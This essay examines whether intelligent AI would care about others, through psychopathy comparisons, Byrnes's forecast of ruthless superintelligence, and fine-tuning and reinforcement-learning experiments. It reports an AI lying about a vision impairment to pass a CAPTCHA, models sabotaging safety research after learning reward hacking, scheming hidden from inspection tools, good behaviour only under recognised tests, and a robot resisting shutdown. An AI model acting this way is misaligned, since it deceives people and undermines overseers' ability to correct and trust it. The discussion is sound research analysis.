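The last argument relies on moral facts. If it is true that other people's suffering matters, just as it is true that there are infinitely many prime numbers, then a mind that got better at discovering truths would eventually discover this one and act on it. Smith's claim that fully rational people would all come to want the same things is one version of this idea.

The argument works only if moral facts exist, an intelligent enough mind would discover them, and discovering them would motivate that mind to act on them. Someone can accept the first two claims and reject the third. A person who doesn't care about others could learn that their suffering matters and still not be motivated to help. In one of the studies that Marshall and colleagues pooled, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders made much the same judgements in moral dilemmas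 as other people, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. The study included only 14 psychopaths, so it is weak evidence that their moral judgement is entirely normal, but even one person who knew right from wrong but didn't care would show that moral judgement does not guarantee motivation.

Smith can reply that a person who recognises a moral truth and isn't moved by it is irrational. He also accuses the amoralist of intellectual arrogance for trusting his own opinion about what rational people would want when nearly everyone else disagrees. Zarpentine answers that the amoralist may reasonably doubt that rational people would ever agree. The amoralist may also think that any existing agreement comes from shared feelings, just as people who dislike coriander agree that it is nasty because of how it tastes to them.

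But even if Smith is right, the argument doesn't show that intelligence brings concern for others. It shows at most that an intelligent mind without concern has a fault, and a mind with that fault can still predict and plan extremely well. The philosopher Philippa Foot asked why an amoral man couldn't treat moral rules as most people treat etiquette. A diplomat, for example, can learn every rule of politeness in a foreign country, predict who will take offence at what, and follow the rules only when it suits him.

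## Whether advanced artificial systems would lack concern

The orthogonality thesis implies that a brilliant and callous machine is possible, but whether engineers will build one depends on how they design and train their systems. Many people imagine that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would behave well only when it suited its purposes, like the diplomat, and journalists have put it more strongly in headlines such as "All AIs are psychopaths".

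### The comparison with psychopaths

Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, defends a limited version of the comparison between AI agents and psychopaths. She argues that both are "amoral" yet "rational", meaning that they lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can still work out how to reach a goal. The psychopaths she has in mind are cold, strategic people who lead fairly normal lives, and the AI agents are programs designed to choose whichever action best achieves a goal that someone has given them. Such an agent, given the goal of winning at chess, would blackmail its opponent if that would work.

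People with psychopathy and chatbots can both imitate feelings they don't have. Nerantzi quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that there were emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A chatbot, whose knowledge of anger comes from text, can recognise an angry customer and write a soothing reply.

Nerantzi also says that AI systems differ from psychopaths because they are not human, there isn't enough evidence that they are conscious or can feel pleasure and pain, and they pursue goals that people give them and cannot reassess those goals. A psychopath does not feel guilt but in principle could, while a system with no feelings could not.

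A psychopath also wants things for himself, such as money, sex, status and excitement. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the University of Southern California, Crable points out that AI lacks even the fear for itself that restrains some human sociopaths. But a machine without fear may also lack greed and boredom. A chess program, for example, has no desire for money. If an AI without concern hurt people, it would more likely be because they stood between it and its goal than because it enjoyed hurting them.

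The comparison also relies on an exaggerated picture of psychopaths. Nerantzi draws on Blair's finding about moral rules and conventions, which later studies did not consistently support. The evidence on empathy suggests that psychopaths have modest deficits on average rather than a complete lack. An AI with no concern for anyone would therefore be a more extreme case than most human psychopaths.

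Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that AI can never have real concern. He claims that nobody can understand harm without having felt pain, and that feeling requires a central nervous system, which can only grow in a living body. He argues that an AI would only simulate sympathy, as a psychopath does, and that its ethics could reverse within a single processing cycle. He gives the example of an AI that needed to pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. It asked a human worker for help, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment.

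Psychopaths have a central nervous system, so having one doesn't guarantee concern. It is also unclear whether concern requires feeling. Railton imagines an agent that gives weight to other people's goals for their own sake without sharing anyone's emotions. Stewart could reply that concern without feeling would be too easy to lose. That depends on how stable a machine's dispositions are, which researchers have begun to test.

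### Byrnes's forecast

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies. He expects this unless someone invents techniques that do not yet exist.

Byrnes mainly discusses "brain-like" AI that learns by reinforcement. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and a numerical reward makes the successful ones more likely. His agents would also plan ahead, using a learned model of the world to predict each action's results. He distinguishes them from language models, the programs behind chatbots, which first learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of human writing.

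Byrnes argues that an AI that could found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, could not be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the rare actions that work, and he thinks only two explanations are realistic.

The first is consequentialism, by which Byrnes means that the system wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about. The search considers any available means, so the system is ruthless unless its programmers prevent it. He says that researchers who built reinforcement learning agents before language models became dominant saw this regularly. Even a harmless-sounding objective can turn dangerous. For example, an AI given the objective "it's good if the human is happy" tries to make her happiness as probable as possible, which it could achieve by drugging her, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad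 to get caught lying".

The second explanation is imitation. Language models learn to produce what people would write, and most people are not ruthless, so Byrnes does not expect language models to be ruthless either. But he thinks imitation cannot lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of AI systems in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they have invented new sciences, as humans did with no outside teacher. To make progress, the systems would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that any reliable way would amount to pursuing an objective, and that over the centuries this would override what the systems had learned from human writing.

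He concludes that either language models will stay limited and a different kind of AI will overtake them, or engineers will turn language models into full consequentialists. He expects the first, but thinks both routes to superintelligence lead to ruthlessness.

Byrnes accepts that humans are consequentialists and that most of them care about others, so his argument does not imply that intelligence destroys concern. He attributes their concern to the social instincts that evolution added, and he worries that nobody knows how to add an equivalent to a machine.

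### Replies to Byrnes

One reader who replied under the essay was moderately optimistic that developers could give a capable AI a decent character, and put the chance that the character would survive further learning at over 50 percent. The reader argued that people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have, which often strengthens those values, and that an AI might do the same. The reader added that developers could keep training the AI's character as it learned. Byrnes answered that people who suggest this rarely explain where the training signal would come from. He thinks an AI that learns indefinitely must check its ideas against some objective, and that maximising the objective would eventually replace the niceness.

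Another reader doubted that consequentialism and imitation are the only options. Byrnes replied that if there were another plausible route to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is weak support for a premise on which the argument depends so heavily. The two can also be combined. A scientist who learned honesty by imitation may plan her experiments ruthlessly and still refuse to fake a result. Byrnes has to show that her honesty would gradually disappear.

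Another reader argued, as Railton could, that selection can favour real concern because pretenders give themselves away, and added that developers can watch an AI far more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes answered with what he calls strategy-stealing. A ruthless agent can notice when honesty is to its advantage and behave honestly, then cheat when cheating works better. He thinks evolution produced people who really care partly because humans do not plan well enough to do better by calculation. He also doubts that keeping up a pretence is hard, since people easily switch between talking about a television character and talking about the actor.

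The strategy-stealing reply is strongest for an agent that plans almost perfectly and whose internal processes nobody can see. Byrnes grants that tools for reading those processes could help, but not enough to make him optimistic. If such a tool revealed scheming, retraining the AI in the same way would produce another schemer, and training it to look innocent to the tool would teach it to hide its scheming.

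Other readers pointed to human cruelty throughout history. Byrnes replied that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not a ruthless sociopath. He agreed that an AI with this mixture could be very dangerous to humans, but his forecast is about an AI with no concern for anyone.

Byrnes made his case in February 2026. One reader had already objected that reinforcement learning made up a growing share of language models' training, so their abilities might no longer come mainly from imitation. Another asked what would change his mind. Byrnes said he would "DEFINITELY" feel confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, without human text, and it wasn't psychopathic. He would probably feel the same if a model still wasn't psychopathic after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language.

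### How easily a model takes on a callous character

The argument that advanced systems could have concern for others starts from their training on human text. A program that learns to predict human writing has to predict letters of condolence, apologies and arguments about fairness, and it may pick up some of the attitudes behind them. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) describes the persona selection model, in which this first stage of training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. But human writing also contains many callous characters, so the theory predicts that training could also bring those out.

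In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested how little training it takes to produce dark personality traits in language models. They modified seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta with a small amount of extra training, known as fine-tuning. The training material was personality questionnaires, with each statement followed by the answer that would score highest for a dark trait. The Machiavellian version had only 36 statements. Other versions covered narcissism, psychopathy or all three traits together, and "light" versions gave the opposite answers. This produced 56 modified models.

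Lulla and colleagues then tested the models with a different dark triad questionnaire, an empathy questionnaire, 20 moral dilemmas, and choices about whether to lie to another player for gain. Each model took the tests five times. The table shows average scores.

| Measure | Unmodified | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
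| Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Not enjoying others' suffering (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Accepts harm that both rules and outcomes count against | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% |
| Lies for gain (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

The training items had not told the models to accept harm or to lie, so the change spread beyond what they were trained on. But the change was not very specific, since the Machiavellian models scored higher on psychopathy than the psychopathic ones. The extra training seems to have brought out a generally villainous character more than a particular trait.

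In the models' self-reports, cognitive empathy stayed level or rose while enjoyment of others' suffering increased. This pattern is closer to the textbook psychopath than to most real ones. Language models are trained on a great deal of crime fiction and popular psychology, so a model playing a psychopath may be reproducing the stereotype.

The questionnaire results are also the least surprising, because a model that has learned to agree with nasty statements will probably agree with more of them. The tests involving dilemmas and lies are better evidence, but the effects on lying were modest. Lulla and colleagues also report that the modified models followed ordinary instructions poorly because they had adapted too closely to short questionnaire answers. The experiment therefore cannot show how a callous model would behave over a long task.

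Lulla and colleagues had given 318 people many of the same tests, and argue that the AI models mirror human patterns. Their argument is more convincing for psychopathy than for narcissism. In people, low affective empathy was the strongest predictor of psychopathy, and the statistical model explained about half the variation in scores. The statistical model for narcissism predicted new cases worse than guessing the average for everyone, so there was no reliable human pattern for the narcissistic AI to match.

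It may be harder to make models more prosocial than less. Lulla told Crable that strongly prosocial prompts make a chatbot "just kind of neutral" and less empathetic than one might expect. In the fine-tuning experiment, however, the light models scored lower than unmodified ones on the dark traits. The scale may explain part of the asymmetry. Unmodified models already scored 4.64 out of 5 on not enjoying others' suffering, so they could rise by at most 0.36 points but fall by as much as 3.64.

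### Whether kind behaviour spreads

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour could spread from one area to others in the same way. They trained a model with reinforcement learning and replaced 5 percent of the usual material with realistic conversations in which the reward depended on 15 traits, including honesty, fairness, caution and protecting people's ability to make their own choices. They gave a comparison model the same amount of training without these conversations.

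The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not used in training, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. The topics tested included deception, cheating, safety and health advice.

In a stricter version, all the special conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, for example, rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another control, which used the original mixture of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, produced no significant improvement. The gains therefore came from what the researchers rewarded, not from the topics of conversation.

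Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The trained model declined to answer 23.9 percent of the time on the alignment tests, versus 13.2 percent for the comparison model, and in everyday chat the rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to corrupt the trained model by fine-tuning it to give bad medical advice. They compared it with a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

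| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall with rewards for beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health advice | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about AI values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but in the trained model the damage spread much less to other areas. This bears on Stewart's claim that an AI's ethics could vanish in an instant, since the trained dispositions mostly survived a deliberate attempt to remove them. But the comparison does not show that the rewards for good behaviour were responsible, because ordinary reinforcement learning might have made the model equally resistant.

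These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes AI more ruthless. They don't refute Byrnes, because the models had already learned from human text, and his forecast is about systems that outgrow it. Jagadeesh and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that fits his worry better. In that study, models began trying to sabotage safety research at about the same point in training that they learned to exploit flaws in their reward.

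In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested compassion more directly. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 computer-written documents that linked helpful AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on 26 questions about the treatment of animals, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions paired with compassionate answers.

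Compassion also seemed to extend to people, whom the documents never mentioned. Models trained on the animal documents scored higher on a 15-question test of compassion for humans than models trained on documents about urban density. This suggests that concern for one kind of being can lead to concern for another, at least in what a model writes.

The document-trained model's lead over the question-and-answer model did not last. After 2,500 examples of ordinary training unrelated to animals, the document-trained model scored 47.9 percent and the question-and-answer model 41.7 percent. After 5,000 examples, they scored 52.2 and 51.7 percent, which is no real difference. The first comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers. The test may also partly measure how well a model answers questions, since ordinary training raised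 the question-and-answer model's score from 40 to nearly 52 percent.

### What behaviour reveals about motives

All of these experiments measured what models wrote or chose, but concern depends on why they did so. People are easily impressed by the writing alone. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had 641 people rate advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People wrote half of the 100 texts, and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote the other half. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the advice, told others that an AI had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

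| Rating (1 to 5) | Human advice | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the friend's emotional state | 3.56 | 4.08 |
| Seems motivated to engage with empathy | 3.92 | 4.23 |

Ratings of whether the writer seemed to share the friend's emotions did not differ significantly. The labels had little effect on any of the ratings. A second experiment with 500 people found the same overall pattern. The texts were not typical, because Festor and colleagues had chosen those that earlier readers thought sounded most human.

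The higher rating for detecting emotions may reflect real cognitive empathy. But the higher rating for motivation rests on a motive that readers inferred from the wording, and a system that did not care about anyone's welfare could have produced the same words.

A model's choices are better evidence of concern than its statements, but a model that suspects a test may behave well because of the test. Suppose that a model with real concern behaves kindly in 95 percent of tests, and one without it does so in 50 percent. If the two are considered equally likely at first, ten kind responses in ten tests make real concern about 600 times as likely as its absence. If the unconcerned model recognises most tests and behaves kindly in 90 percent of them, the same ten responses make real concern only 1.7 times as likely. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but it shows that awareness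 of tests can make good behaviour much weaker evidence of concern.

To address this problem, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at 16 tests based on real users' conversations, which should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of them, so its good behaviour wasn't limited to artificial questions. However, the average gain on these 16 tests was 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. Test awareness could explain some of that gap, though the two groups of tests also measured different things.

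Better evidence would come from situations that the model could not distinguish from real use and in which helping someone conflicted with its assigned goal. This would be like testing whether people help others against their own interests when nobody is watching. Even if the model helped, the test would not show whether it wanted the person to be well or had learned a rule about helping.

### Building concern in

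The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks machines will need something to lose. Crable describes a 2019 paper in which Damasio and Kingson Man proposed giving an AI internal variables that represent its own "integrity" or "health". The AI would try to keep these variables in a balance that undesirable actions would upset and good ones would restore. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

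Damasio also co-wrote *Preventing antisocial robots*, a 2023 article by Christov-Moore and colleagues. Lulla and colleagues cite its warning that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to predict people's feelings but gives them no capacity to share those feelings. A system that could recognise when someone was most vulnerable might use that information to manipulate them.

A hospital robot could be made artificially vulnerable by giving it an internal health score. The score would fall when its battery ran low or a joint overheated, so the robot would learn to look after itself. If the score also fell when a patient cried out, the robot would have a reason to lift patients gently, even in situations its programmers had not foreseen.

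Vulnerability might help a machine represent what harm is, but something else has to make harm to others matter to it. A robot that protected only its own battery would be selfish. Psychopathic people can be hurt, but that doesn't reliably make them care when others are hurt.

Linking the score to the patient's cries also raises Byrnes's problem again. A robot trying to keep its score up could lift the patient gently, but it could also sedate her or switch off its microphone, much as people look away from someone in distress. An AI that planned better than any human might be much better at finding ways to keep its score up without helping her.

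A drive for self-preservation could be dangerous. A robot that treated damage to itself as bad would have a reason to resist engineers who wanted to switch it off. Crable makes the related point that threatening an AI with shutdown whenever it breaks moral rules might only teach it to avoid detection.

Others doubt that anyone can build artificial feeling. Nerantzi notes that scientists do not yet know which brain processes generate emotions, so engineers have nothing to copy, though she cites two who think a robot with emotions is possible in principle. Stewart considers artificial feeling infeasible because he thinks a working nervous system has to grow from an embryo. His objection matters less if concern doesn't require feeling. The hospital robot could then have concern without suffering, by giving the patient's welfare weight for its own sake when it makes decisions.

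Byrnes is trying to work out how to build a powerful consequentialist AI that isn't ruthless, using human social instincts as a guide. He thinks a solution probably exists, because humans are an example of one. But he can't rule out that becoming a kind human depends on growing up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed, which would be impractical for a machine.
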